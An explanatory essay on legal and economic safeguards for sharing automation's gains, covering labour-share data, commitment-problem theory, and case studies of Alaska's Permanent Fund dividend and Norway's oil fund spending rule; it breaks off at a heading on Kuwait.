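# Keeping the gains of automation shared with ordinary people: legal and economic safeguards and how long they last

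## Why sharing the gains of automation is hard to guarantee

Automation usually raises output, but it also changes who receives the income. When a factory replaces ten weavers with a power loom, cloth becomes cheaper, the weavers lose their wages, and the loom's owner collects the profit. In the past, most displaced workers eventually found other work because people could still do many things that machines could not. The Oxford economist Carvalho points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that industrial machines took over manual tasks and left people to specialise in tasks that need intelligence. AI now competes for those tasks, so displaced workers may no longer have other work to move into.

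If machines come to do most work, most income will go to whoever owns the machines or taxes them. Proposals for sharing that income include taxes on AI companies, public investment funds, equal cash payments to every citizen, and company shares that people own outright. Keeping such a scheme going for a century is much harder than designing one that works in its first year, because governments, owners and technology will all change, and the people who would gain from ending the scheme may be far more powerful than the people who live on it.

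The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the US labour share at around 60% for more than a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly measure is now well below that. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The fall continued into the third quarter, when the share for nonfarm businesses was 1.6% lower than a year before (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). AI probably explains little of the drop since 2000, because most of it came before AI was widely used. Fortune (2026) put the average for the decade so far at 55.6%.

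Only part of the capital share is a windfall, because some of it covers the cost of a machine and the return that makes building it worthwhile. Automation rent is the income above what it takes to bring a machine or AI system into use, and it goes to whoever owns or controls the system. Suppose an AI system costs a firm $1 million a year, including a normal return to investors, and replaces work that cost $5 million. The $4 million difference is automation rent. The firm may keep it, or the AI company may capture it by charging more, and competition can shrink it by forcing prices down. In principle, a government can tax the rent heavily and people will still build the machine, but the rent is hard to measure. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests counting profits above their level before a firm adopted AI, or above-normal returns on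 software and similar assets. Firms could dispute either baseline for years.

A stabiliser is a legal or economic arrangement meant to keep a distribution of income in place when governments, owners or technology change. A fund whose capital the legislature may not spend is a stabiliser, as is a pension law that millions of voters rely on, but a one-off cheque is not.

### What it would cost

If output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, workers receive 60 and owners 40. Suppose automation then triples output to 300 while the labour share falls to 10%. Wages drop from 60 to 30, and capital income rises from 40 to 270. Replacing the lost 30 would take about 11% of capital income (30/270) and leave owners with 240, six times what they had before.

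The answer depends heavily on growth. If output grows by a factor g while the labour share falls from s₀ to s₁, the fraction of capital income that restores the old wage bill is:

t = (s₀/g − s₁) / (1 − s₁)

If the labour share again falls from 60% to 10%, replacing the lost wages takes 56% of capital income when output doesn't grow, and a third when output grows by half (g = 1.5). If output grows sixfold, it takes nothing, since 10% of 600 equals the old wages. Compensation is therefore most expensive when automation displaces workers without raising output much. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a related result in a fuller model, where the productivity of AI determines both how much workers lose and the size of the tax base available to compensate them.

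Restoring the old wage bill is also a modest goal. Giving workers 60% of the new output would mean 180 instead of 60, and would take 150 of the 270 in capital income, or 56%. Even the modest goal would require a rate above 11%, because owners can move profits abroad, part of capital income only replaces worn-out equipment, and the government would have to make up the taxes it used to collect on wages. These problems would have to be very large to make the scheme unaffordable in an economy three times as rich.

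How much a country redistributes is already largely a political choice. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) compares countries by the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. In 2019 the United States, the United Kingdom and Finland had almost identical coefficients before taxes and benefits, at 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, their coefficients were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273.

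### What a small yearly risk does over a century

A scheme that faces a 2% chance of repeal each year has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of lasting a century. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, the chance rises to about 61%. Over a four-year term of government, the two schemes' chances of survival are much closer, at 92% and 98%. To give a scheme a 90% chance of lasting a century, its designers would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1%.

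These figures assume that the risk is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. In practice, the risk varies. It may fall as a scheme ages, because a payment that has run for thirty years has defenders that a new one lacks. It can also rise suddenly when a war or a budget crisis endangers a scheme that was safe for decades. The figures show how small risks accumulate and are not a forecast for any particular law. Automation could raise the risk over time, because the people a scheme protects may lose the means to defend it.

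### The commitment problem

A legislature that creates a citizens' dividend cannot stop a later legislature from ending it. This is an example of the commitment problem, in which those who hold power today cannot bind those who will hold it later. A single ruler has the same problem binding his future self. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied the problem between seventeenth-century English kings and their lenders. A king who needs a loan has reason to promise repayment, but once he has the money, he has a reason to break the promise. In 1604–05 the Crown took £111,891 in a forced loan, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363.

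A king who expects to borrow again has some incentive to repay his debts. North and Weingast thought this incentive too weak to rely on, partly because a ruler fighting for survival cares little about future loans, and defaults had often accompanied major wars. Rulers also turned on their old lenders when a more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. This is a worrying precedent for automation, because machines would replace workers as a source of revenue.

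In North and Weingast's account, solving the problem required a constraint on the ruler. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which deposed James II, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years. They conclude that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties must still have an incentive to keep the bargain after making it.

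Historians have disputed how much changed in 1688. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises critics who argue that the most important reforms came earlier and that interest rates on government debt did not improve sharply afterwards. A different objection is more relevant to the design of stabilisers. In *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, Stasavage (2002) argues that giving more bodies a veto can make a government's promises more believable, depending on the partisan interests in the society. An upper house or a court therefore protects a dividend only if the people who control it want the dividend to continue.

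The handbook chapter *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) makes a distinction that explains why promises to the poor are so fragile. It separates de jure power, which political institutions grant, from de facto power, which comes from economic resources and the ability to act together. Medieval peasants, for example, had no legal say in government but could sometimes revolt. De facto power is often temporary, because strikes end and crowds disperse, so gains that rest on it alone are likely to be reversed. A group that has the upper hand for the moment does better to change the institutions so that it will have legal power later, as English merchants and gentry did against the Stuart kings.

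A small model in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which accompanied the three economists' Nobel prize, shows the mechanism. Ordinary people can put their assets into a formal sector with return A or an informal sector with a lower return B. A ruling elite takes everything it can tax, which is all of their formal income and a fraction θ of their informal income. People therefore stay in the informal sector and keep (1 − θ)B per unit of assets. A revolution always succeeds in this model, but it destroys part of the economy. If a fraction μ survives, people end up with μA. They revolt when

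μ > (1 − θ)B/A

and an elite that foresees this grants democracy first. With A = 10, B = 5 and θ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.3. If more than 30% of the economy would survive a revolution, people get the vote. If less would survive, the elite keeps power and taxes them at the maximum rate. Automated police and armies would make a revolt more destructive or simply defeat it, and either change removes the elite's reason to concede anything.

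The same logic explains why voting rights and constitutional social rights matter so much in the history of welfare. When rulers promise benefits under threat, the promise stops being credible once the threat passes. *Crisis without Collapse* describes the welfare state as a technology for making such promises last, and adds that redistribution holds its level only if the political work continues.

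### When a state no longer needs its workers

To make rulers or owners keep a promise, people need something they can withhold, such as work, taxes, military service or votes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will remove most of this leverage. They start from the premise that states serve citizens partly because they depend on them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Elections are the visible part of this arrangement, but states depend on people even without them. A dictatorship also needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders.

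AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce most output, tax revenue comes from the profits they generate instead of the population's skill and effort. A government with automated security forces does not have to rely on soldiers who might hesitate to fire on their neighbours, and surveillance can let it break up a protest before it starts. This could happen without anyone planning it, because states and companies adopt AI to cut costs and keep up with competitors. Elections might continue while voters had less and less influence over the government.

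If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them. In the terms of Kulveit and colleagues, this redistribution shifts the burden from the economy onto the state, which gains economic leverage over its citizens just as they lose theirs over it.

*Is democracy a fad* extends Acemoglu and Robinson's theory into the future: industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy and more to fear from revolt, and full automation would reverse both changes. Carvalho expects that elites who no longer need workers would have no incentive to support a basic income. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks democracy rests on the economy's need for the population, and worries that this arrangement is already starting to fail. Bell and Korinek (2024),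 in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a loop in which inequality weakens democratic institutions, which then cannot reduce inequality.

Full employment would not necessarily keep the gains shared. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, imagines that people displaced by AI all find work in care, hospitality and entertainment, where customers want a human being. They would have wages but little leverage, because a strike by podcasters or personal chefs cannot halt a country the way a truck drivers' strike can.

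This argument is theoretical, because no society has yet run without human labour. The nearest evidence comes from states that live on oil, such as Norway and Kuwait, and these differ a good deal. One objection is that votes, courts and habits may persist after workers are no longer needed. Borretti himself gives the best example. Retired people have no jobs, yet he thinks no other group in Western countries has more power, because those who do the work and carry the weapons would rather live in an orderly society. He still thinks such an arrangement would be fragile. The example is also weaker than it looks, because pensioners live among workers who are often their own children and who expect to draw a pension one day, while owners of AI companies have no such expectation about a citizens' dividend.

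The theory of Acemoglu and colleagues partly supports the reply. In their framework, political institutions are durable, and overturning them typically takes a large shift in power. But concentrated wealth gives the rich power, which they can use to obtain institutions that favour them. On this reading, democracy could last for decades after workers are no longer needed, but it would be rash to count on centuries.

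*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* more directly disputes the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It argues that if human wages disappear, income would go by default to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if AI systems did earn their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. It also argues that the people who formally control a state would keep that control, with honest AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and that because the process is gradual, societies could deal with problems as they emerge. These are good objections, but they offer ordinary people much less reassurance, because the same essay accepts that power could pass to a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials. Some forecasts of wealth after full automation also suggest this outcome.

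Waiting for problems to emerge is also risky if solving them depends on workers' leverage. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri considers it easier to find a replacement for wages than to win the institutions that would provide it. Organised workers won much of the welfare state through strikes and elites' fear of revolution, and both will diminish as AI replaces more workers. Voters could still demand a basic income, but Sterri doubts that they would coordinate and thinks they might blame immigrants or foreign powers instead. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends that legislatures tax AI before governments lose the incentive. An early law is worth having, but it would be passed while workers still have leverage, so its design has to allow for a time when they may not.

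### How protections fail, and where to place them

A public fund that owned 10% of a country's AI companies and paid every resident an equal dividend each year could fail in four ways.

Repeal means the legislature formally abolishes the fund and sells its shares. Diversion means the government keeps the fund but spends its income on something else, such as the army or a tax cut. Exclusion means the government narrows who is entitled to the payment, for instance by dropping recent immigrants or anyone born after a certain date.

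Dilution is the shrinking of a claim through inflation, new share issues or growth outside the assets it covers. A fund's stake might shrink because the companies issue new shares cheaply to other investors, or its share of profits might shrink because new companies in which it holds nothing earn most of them. A payment fixed in money shrinks fastest, relative to incomes, when automation succeeds. Suppose a country pays a dividend of $5,000 and its average income is $50,000. If incomes grow by 10% a year, the low end of a range that Amodei considers, the dividend falls from 10% of average income to 1.5% in twenty years without any vote to cut it. For this reason, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends considering linking a basic income to total output, disposable income or the capital stock.

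The four risks add up. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of ruining the scheme in any year, the combined risk would be about 2% a year, and the chance of lasting a century would be back at 13%. A fund with excellent protection against repeal alone would still be unlikely to last that long.

Designers can protect shared gains through a constitution, individual property rights, an independent trustee, or a large group of beneficiaries who vote. Writing a rule into a constitution entrenches it, making it harder to change than an ordinary law, so repeal is slow and conspicuous. Entrenchment does less to prevent diversion and dilution unless the drafters foresaw them. For example, a clause that protects a fund's capital may leave its income free for other uses. Some governments also ignore their constitutions, as Acemoglu and colleagues observed of Zimbabwe.

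If each person holds shares in their own name, a government that wants to take them back has to expropriate millions of owners. The courts that would hear those owners' cases also protect the property of the rich, so wealthy people have their own reason to defend property rights. But people can sell their shares, often cheaply and when they most need cash, and children born after the distribution receive nothing unless the law provides new shares for them.

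An independent trustee manages the assets, and ministers cannot instruct it. Central banks are the familiar model, and the Royal Swedish Academy mentions them as a way for governments to commit to stable inflation. A trustee is well placed to resist diversion, which tends to happen in ordinary budget years when few people are watching. But the legislature wrote the trustee's mandate and can usually rewrite it or appoint more compliant trustees.

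Voters who benefit from a scheme can protect it even if it has no special legal status, because politicians who cut a payment to most of the electorate risk losing office. These voters are likely to notice a repeal at once but dilution more slowly. They may even favour excluding some recipients, since removing a tenth of the people who receive a fixed total shared equally raises everyone else's payment by 11%. Their protection also lasts only as long as governments have to care about votes, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will always be the case.

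## The Alaska Permanent Fund: a protected fund and an unprotected dividend

Alaska has tried two of these protections side by side since 1982. Its constitution protects the Alaska Permanent Fund, a pool of investments bought with oil revenue, while the yearly dividend that residents receive from it has depended mainly on voters. The fund held $91.9 billion in June 2026. The dividend that October was a little over a quarter of the amount set by the formula in state law. Some proposals for sharing income from AI take Alaska as a model, and they need to specify whether they are copying the protected fund or the unprotected dividend.

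### The locked account and the open one

In the mid-1970s Alaska expected large oil revenues, and Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of them for later generations and protect that money from wasteful spending. The state constitution banned dedicated revenue, meaning income that a law reserves in advance for one purpose, because its drafters wanted the legislature and the governor to weigh all spending together each year. Hammond therefore needed an amendment, which voters approved in 1976. As Justice Winfree (2017) recounts in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, the amendment puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and related income into the fund and allows the state to use the principal only for investments that produce income. Spending the principal would take another amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber and then a popular vote.

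The fund's income has much weaker protection. Under the amendment, it goes to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". Legislators added that phrase to give their successors flexibility, including the option of paying a dividend. Since 1982 the income has gone into a separate account, now called the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend through the ordinary budget.

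When a share rises in value, most of the gain counts as principal until the fund sells the share. The gain then passes to the earnings reserve, where legislators can spend it. The draft accounts in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026) put the principal at $73.7 billion in June 2026. Of this, $14.4 billion consisted of gains that would become spendable on sale, so only $59.4 billion had lasting protection.

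APFC is the state agency that manages both accounts. Four of its six trustees are members of the public with financial experience. The governor appoints them to staggered four-year terms and can remove them only for cause. The trustees choose the investments, but the legislature approves the agency's budget and decides what happens to the earnings.

The first dividend law, passed in 1980, assigned larger payments to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for violating the federal constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and every eligible Alaskan received the same $1,000 that year.

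The dividend formula has hardly changed since. APFC adds up the fund's net income over the past five fiscal years, leaving out gains on assets it has not sold, and takes 21% of the total. Half of that amount goes to dividends, which the state divides equally among eligible residents. The October 2026 payment would have used the fiscal years ending in June 2022 to June 2026. That income was $4.54 billion in 2022 and $2.49 billion in 2023 (APFC's financial history), $4.2 billion in 2024 (APFC 2024), and $5.87 billion in 2025 and $8.19 billion in 2026 (2026 accounts).

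- Five-year net income: 4.54 + 2.49 + 4.2 + 5.87 + 8.19 = $25.3 billion
- Income available for distribution: 21% of $25.3 billion = $5.31 billion
- Amount for dividends: half of $5.31 billion = $2.66 billion
- Payment to each of 600,000 people: about $4,400, before administrative costs

If late approvals brought the number of recipients to 650,000, the figure would be about $4,100. Because 20% of a five-year total equals one average year's income, the formula gives residents slightly more than half of that amount. A poor year such as 2023 lowers the payment for five years but does not eliminate it.

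### How the dividend lost its formula

The formula governed the dividend for more than three decades. Then the oil price fell and the state ran short of money. In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, in line with the formula. In June Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, leaving $695.65 million, and residents received $1,022 each. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it met in July and did not hold one.

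State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to dedicate the fund's income to dividends. On their reading, the dividend law had done so, and the money moved automatically each year, leaving the governor nothing to veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017. The 1976 amendment had added an exception to the ban on dedicated revenue, "as provided in" the new clause on the fund. The court reasoned that the clause provides only one dedication, the mineral revenue that goes into the fund. Its sentence on income lets legislators put the money in an account other than the general fund, but not reserve it for a purpose in advance. If it did allow that, the exception would defeat the ban. The court also looked for signs that the people who wrote and approved the amendment had intended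 such a large change, and found almost no discussion of it in the hearings, the newspapers or the ballot summary. It concluded that without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

Legislators had voted the money for dividends every year since 1982, apparently because they feared this constitutional problem. The payment looked automatic only because the vote was routine. The court had also upheld a similar veto in 2006, when a governor cut longevity bonuses that a statute required the state to pay. In Alaska, a formula in an ordinary statute therefore guarantees a payment only if each year's budget funds it.

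In 2018 the legislature passed Senate Bill 26, which lets the state draw on the fund every year for the rest of its budget as well as the dividend. The state may transfer 5% of the fund's average market value, measured over the first five of the previous six fiscal years, from the earnings reserve to the general fund. The dividend now comes out of the general fund after that transfer. Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) shows that the old dividend formula stayed in law alongside the new rule. Legislators have ignored the old formula since.

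The two rules are hard to reconcile. A dividend under the old formula would have taken two-thirds of the $4.0 billion transfer for the fiscal year that began in July 2026. But the 2018 law does help the fund by setting a sensible limit on withdrawals. If the trustees meet their goal of earning 5% a year after inflation, a 5% transfer leaves the fund's real value roughly constant. This limit is also ordinary law, so the legislature can change it. In March 2026 the Senate Finance Committee held hearings on a bill to change the calculation, the Alaska Legislature's *SB 274* (2026), and kept it in committee.

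### The 2026 dividend

Governor Mike Dunleavy put a full formula dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected the full dividend every time. *First the House budget had no PFD* (Sabbatini, 2026) describes the last attempt to pass a full Permanent Fund dividend (PFD). A February draft of the House budget contained no dividend, as a placeholder. On 1 April the House Finance Committee voted 6–5 to add a full dividend, costing $2.47 billion. About $1 billion would come from the general fund and the rest from the Constitutional Budget Reserve, the state's main savings account, which held about $3 billion. Using the reserve requires a three-quarters vote in both chambers. Calvin Schrage, one of the committee's chairs, did not think there were enough votes and warned that the committee was giving people false hope.

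The full dividend, by then about $3,800 a person, stayed in the House budget for nine days. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reported that three minority Republicans joined the majority to remove the withdrawal from savings, and the House settled on about $1,500. One of the three, Jeremy Bynum, had proposed paying for the dividend from savings but now said that the state could not afford it. Even the smaller dividend would cost about $1 billion, or 15% of the general-purpose money in the budget. The House passed the budget, which included an extra $148 million for public schools, by 21 votes to 19 on 13 April.

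DeLena Johnson, the Republican minority leader, predicted that the $1,500 dividend would only go down. The final budget set the dividend at $1,000 plus a $200 energy relief payment, according to The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026). These payments to nearly 600,000 people total about $720 million, or 18% of the $4.0 billion transfer.

APFC (2026) reported a return of 12.42% for the year to June and a transfer of $3.8 billion to the general fund, but the legislature did not adjust the principal for inflation. State law calls for a yearly transfer from the earnings reserve to the principal to offset inflation, but this also requires a budget vote. The amount due for 2026 was $1.56 billion, according to APFC's accounts. Legislators transferred nothing in seven of the eleven years from 2016 to 2026, though they transferred an extra $4 billion in 2020. After counting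 the adjustment they have approved for 2027, the shortfall since 2016 is $4.6 billion.

When legislators skipped the adjustment, that money stayed in the fund's earnings reserve, where they can spend it, instead of moving to the principal, where they cannot. The constitution has kept politicians from spending the principal for fifty years, but it did not stop the principal from losing purchasing power.

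### Why a popular payment lost

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has had no general statewide tax since (Juneau Empire, 2026). When oil revenue falls, legislators can cut services, spend savings, bring in a new tax or cut the dividend. The dividend is an obvious target because even at $1,000 a person it cost $685.3 million in 2025, more than any state department except education and health (Chilkat Valley News).

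Legislators also faced fixed deadlines. In 2017 the formula would have paid about $2,350, but the legislature set the dividend at $1,100. Representative Andy Josephson told Alaska Public Media (*PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half*) that the House majority had not wanted to cut the dividend without new revenue, but the alternative was a government shutdown on 1 July. A shutdown would have done immediate and visible harm, while most households could live with a smaller cheque in October.

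The choice also divides voters by income. Cutting everyone's payment by $3,200, roughly the gap between the formula and the 2026 dividend, takes $12,800 from a family of four. That is about a quarter of the income of a family earning $50,000 and about 4% for one earning $300,000. For this reason, Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that the cuts fall hardest on middle- and lower-income families. An income tax that raised the same money would cost most of these families less. High earners without children do better under dividend cuts, and they can keep that advantage without winning an argument against dividends, as long as the legislature fails to agree on a tax.

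The voting rules helped those who wanted a smaller dividend. A governor can cut a budget item but cannot raise it, and overriding the cut takes three-quarters of legislators. Paying a full dividend from savings requires a three-quarters vote in both chambers, while a simple majority can shrink the dividend. Voters elected Dunleavy twice, but his support for a full dividend was not enough to produce one. Before 2016, a politician who wanted a smaller dividend had to break publicly with a long-standing practice. Now the dividend's supporters have to assemble a majority every spring, in some years starting from a draft budget that includes no dividend.

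Elections might still push the payment up. Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*, an article critical of the cuts, pointed out in 2025 that recent dividends had been higher in election years and suggested that the pattern would continue in 2026. Legislators have a motive to raise the payment, because it goes out about a month before the November vote. The 2026 payment was $1,200, up from $1,000 in 2025. In 2024, another election year, it was $1,702, as the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702* reported, and the 2022 payment was also high.

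Dividends have not been high in every election year. Walker's veto came in an election year, and the 2020 dividend was no higher than the $1,000 paid in 2025, which Fortune (2025) called the lowest since 2020. Oil prices also rose in 2022 and 2026, giving legislators more money to share out. If each election-year dividend were equally likely to be high or low, three high ones in a row would occur one time in eight. Elections may well have a real effect, but in 2026 it was worth at most $200 a person, compared with a gap of more than $3,000 between the dividend and the formula amount.

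### The case for and against a constitutional guarantee

In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed to take the decision away from the legislature. His amendment, the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23*, would move the earnings reserve into the principal on 30 June 2027 and require the state to pay a dividend from fiscal year 2028. The Alaska Governor's Office's *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* describes the dividend as a 50/50 split of the yearly draw between residents and the state. Half of the current $4.0 billion transfer would be about $3,300 a person, which is less than the old formula would pay but nearly three times what Alaskans received in 2026. Dunleavy paired the amendment with a tighter cap on state spending and a 4% summer sales tax that would last until 2034.

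The main argument for the guarantee is that without one, lawmakers have bargained over the dividend for ten years, and residents cannot know in spring what they will get in autumn. Lawmakers spend much of each four-month session debating how to divide limited money among schools, public safety, the dividend and other uses, according to Alaska Public Media's *Would Gov. Dunleavy's fiscal plan solve Alaska's long-running budget issues?* (2026). Neal Foster, the only member of the House majority to vote for the full dividend in committee, called it "the people's money". A fixed share is also a better design than a fixed sum because the payment would rise with the fund and fall after bad years in the market, so the state would never owe residents more than half of what it drew.

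Opponents doubt that the state can afford to give up that half. Persily (2026), in *Dunleavy writing constitutional checks he can't cover*, criticizes the governor for promising the dividend before the state has a balanced budget. The guarantee would have cost about $1.3 billion more than the 2026 dividend, almost nine times the extra money that the House voted for schools. If oil revenue then fell, legislators would have to cover the whole shortfall by cutting services or raising taxes, because the constitution would forbid them to cut the dividend. The drafters of Alaska's constitution banned dedicated revenue to avoid this kind of rigidity.

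Supporters of the smaller dividend also see public services as a way to share the state's wealth. Josephson defended the House budget as one that affects every Alaskan. Besides the school money, it included $17 million to restore and expand a heating assistance programme for people on low incomes. *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September the state announced another $115 million for schools, funded by extra oil revenue from the war in Iran. A child in a class of thirty may gain more from a second teacher than from a larger cheque to her parents, and families cannot buy roads or courts with their dividends.

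How far this is right depends on what the state would do if it paid the full dividend. If it would close schools, cutting the dividend protects poorer families, who can least afford alternatives. If it would bring back an income tax, cutting the dividend mainly spares high earners the tax, since the schools would be funded either way. Alaska's cuts have probably done some of both. Cash also has a practical advantage because residents can see when it shrinks. Anyone can compare a $1,200 dividend with a $4,400 one, but very few people could say what share of the fund's income reached them through the state budget, or notice if it fell by half.

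SJR 23 went to the Senate Finance Committee on 23 January 2026, and the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23* (2026) record lists no further action. Earlier attempts also failed. Dunleavy and a bipartisan group of legislators backed a guarantee in 2021. The House voted down another in 2024, the Juneau Empire reported. That guarantee would have restored the old formula unless lawmakers adopted a new one. Stone reported at the time that a formula dividend would cost $2.3 billion, about a third of the state's general-purpose revenue. An amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber before voters can consider it, so legislators who want to keep control of the money can block a guarantee even if most Alaskans would vote for one.

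The fund's trustees want a different amendment. APFC (2025) proposes merging the two accounts into a single endowment with automatic inflation protection and letting the legislature decide the split between dividends and services. Dunleavy's plan would also merge the accounts, so the two proposals differ mainly on the dividend. The trustees' version would end skipped inflation adjustments and, by APFC's estimate, give constitutional protection to 95% of the fund, but the legislature could still set the dividend at zero.

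## Norway and Kuwait: sharing oil income with and without an elected parliament

Norway's oil fund is more than twenty times the size of Alaska's, and no constitutional clause protects it. A simple majority in parliament could vote to spend all of it. Since 2001, Norwegian governments have instead aimed to limit withdrawals over time to 4% of the fund a year, and later to 3%.

Kuwait began saving for later generations fourteen years before Norway did, under a law that banned all withdrawals. Its fund has survived an invasion. But in May 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament, and the government has since taken citizenship from more than 70,000 people, which puts their share of the country's oil wealth at risk.

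Norway and Kuwait both earn a great deal from oil, an industry that employs few people, so they are a rough guide to a state that would live on income from AI.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway's parliament created the country's oil fund by law in 1990. Under the present law, the state's entire net cash flow from oil and gas goes into this fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. Money leaves the fund only when parliament votes to move it into the budget, so ministers cannot spend a windfall directly. If high prices bring in an extra NOK 100 billion, all of it goes into the fund, and at a spending rate of 3% a year, the government can spend about NOK 3 billion more each year.

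The law does not limit how much parliament may withdraw. In 2001, Jens Stoltenberg's first government introduced a guideline that withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected real return, meaning its return after inflation, which the government put at 4%. The Norwegian government's *Background* paper on the framework explains that many countries had spent temporary resource income in a short boom and then struggled when it ran out, and that Norway wanted later generations to benefit from the oil as well. Spending only the real return preserves the fund's purchasing power, as Alaska's 5% limit does for its fund.

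In 2017 the government lowered the figure from 4% to 3%. *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports that an expert commission had recommended the change. On a fund of today's size, it reduces the amount politicians can spend under the rule by NOK 227 billion a year. Norway thus tightened a rule that had almost no legal protection, while Alaska's legislators repeatedly skipped the inflation adjustment that their own law called for.

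From 1998 to 2025 the fund earned 4.3% a year after inflation and costs, according to *Key figures* from NBIM, the arm of Norway's central bank that runs it. A fund that earns 4.3% and pays out 3% grows by 1.3% a year in real terms, or 38% over 25 years. Norway's fund was worth NOK 22,683 billion on 30 June 2026, according to NBIM's *The investments*. That is about NOK 4 million for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents.

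### Why the rule has held

Norwegian politicians have kept to the rule of spending about 3% of the oil fund a year partly because it has been easy to follow. The IMF (2025) put the fund at about 400% of mainland GDP in 2023 and 490% in 2024 (mainland GDP leaves out oil and gas). Three per cent of the fund therefore rose from 12% to nearly 15% of mainland GDP. When the fund grows quickly, politicians can follow the rule and still spend more almost every year, so few have had to choose between the rule and a popular programme.

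The rule is also easy to check. The 2015 commission considered it simple and easy to communicate, according to conclusions published by the Norwegian government. An opposition politician or a journalist can divide the year's withdrawal by the size of the fund to see whether the government has exceeded the limit. Alaska's dividend formula was just as public, but ignoring it cost residents only that year's cheque, while overspending in Norway would shrink the fund.

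The parties broadly agree on the rule, as *The budgetary rule*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki copied from Wikipedia, also notes. Each of the larger parties can expect to be in opposition some of the time, and a government that broke the limit would make it easier for its rivals to do the same later. This is close to what North and Weingast meant by a self-enforcing bargain. Norway also taxes its residents' incomes, which gives its legislators a source of money that Alaska's lack.

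Finally, the guideline allows larger withdrawals in bad years. It ties withdrawals to the real return "over time" and requires governments to take the state of the economy into account. During the pandemic most countries borrowed, while Norway temporarily drew more from its fund, as the Norwegian government explained to parliament. Under a strict yearly cap, the government might have abandoned the rule at that point. The drawback of this flexibility is that a government can always call its overspending temporary, and whether it is depends on what later governments do.

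### Services instead of a dividend

Norway pays no oil dividend. The government uses its withdrawal from the oil fund to cover the gap between what it spends and what it collects from the rest of the economy, so the money reaches people as hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes. The 2026 budget withdraws a record NOK 579 billion, about 2.8% of the fund, according to UAO Fiduciary's *Norway's spending rule is where intergenerational duty becomes arithmetic*, a newsletter for large investors. That is roughly NOK 103,000 (about $10,000) per resident, some eight times Alaska's dividend that year, though Alaska's fund also pays for public services.

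The rule does not require the government to spend the NOK 579 billion in a way that benefits everyone, so the government could comply while spending it all on fighter jets or a tax cut for the rich. The Norwegian government says the fund's purpose includes saving for pensions, but no Norwegian has a personal account in it. The rule protects only the size of the fund, so how the money is shared depends on voters. This has worked well in a country where most people use the public services and can vote out a government that neglects them. If Norway's elections had stopped mattering, the rule would still have preserved a very large fund, but whoever was in charge could have decided who benefited from it.

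The current pressure on the limit comes from the cost of an ageing population and demands for spending on the energy transition, according to UAO Fiduciary. NBIM itself has proposed a different withdrawal rule. European Pensions' *Norway's NBIM outlines alternative rule for GPFG withdrawals* reported that NBIM simulated markets, oil revenue, the exchange rate and the state budget to look for a rule that would meet short-term needs while preserving the fund's long-term value.

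A long fall in share prices would be a harder test than either. Shares make up 72.1% of the fund, according to European Pensions' *Norway's GPFG returns record high 9.4% on its investments in H1 2026* (2026), and NBIM warns that the fund's value could drop significantly. If the fund lost a third of its value, 3% of what remained would be NOK 454 billion, NOK 125 billion less than the 2026 withdrawal. The government would then have to cut services, raise taxes or withdraw more than the limit for as long as prices stayed low. Norway has not yet had to do this for many years in a row.

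### Kuwait's ban on withdrawals

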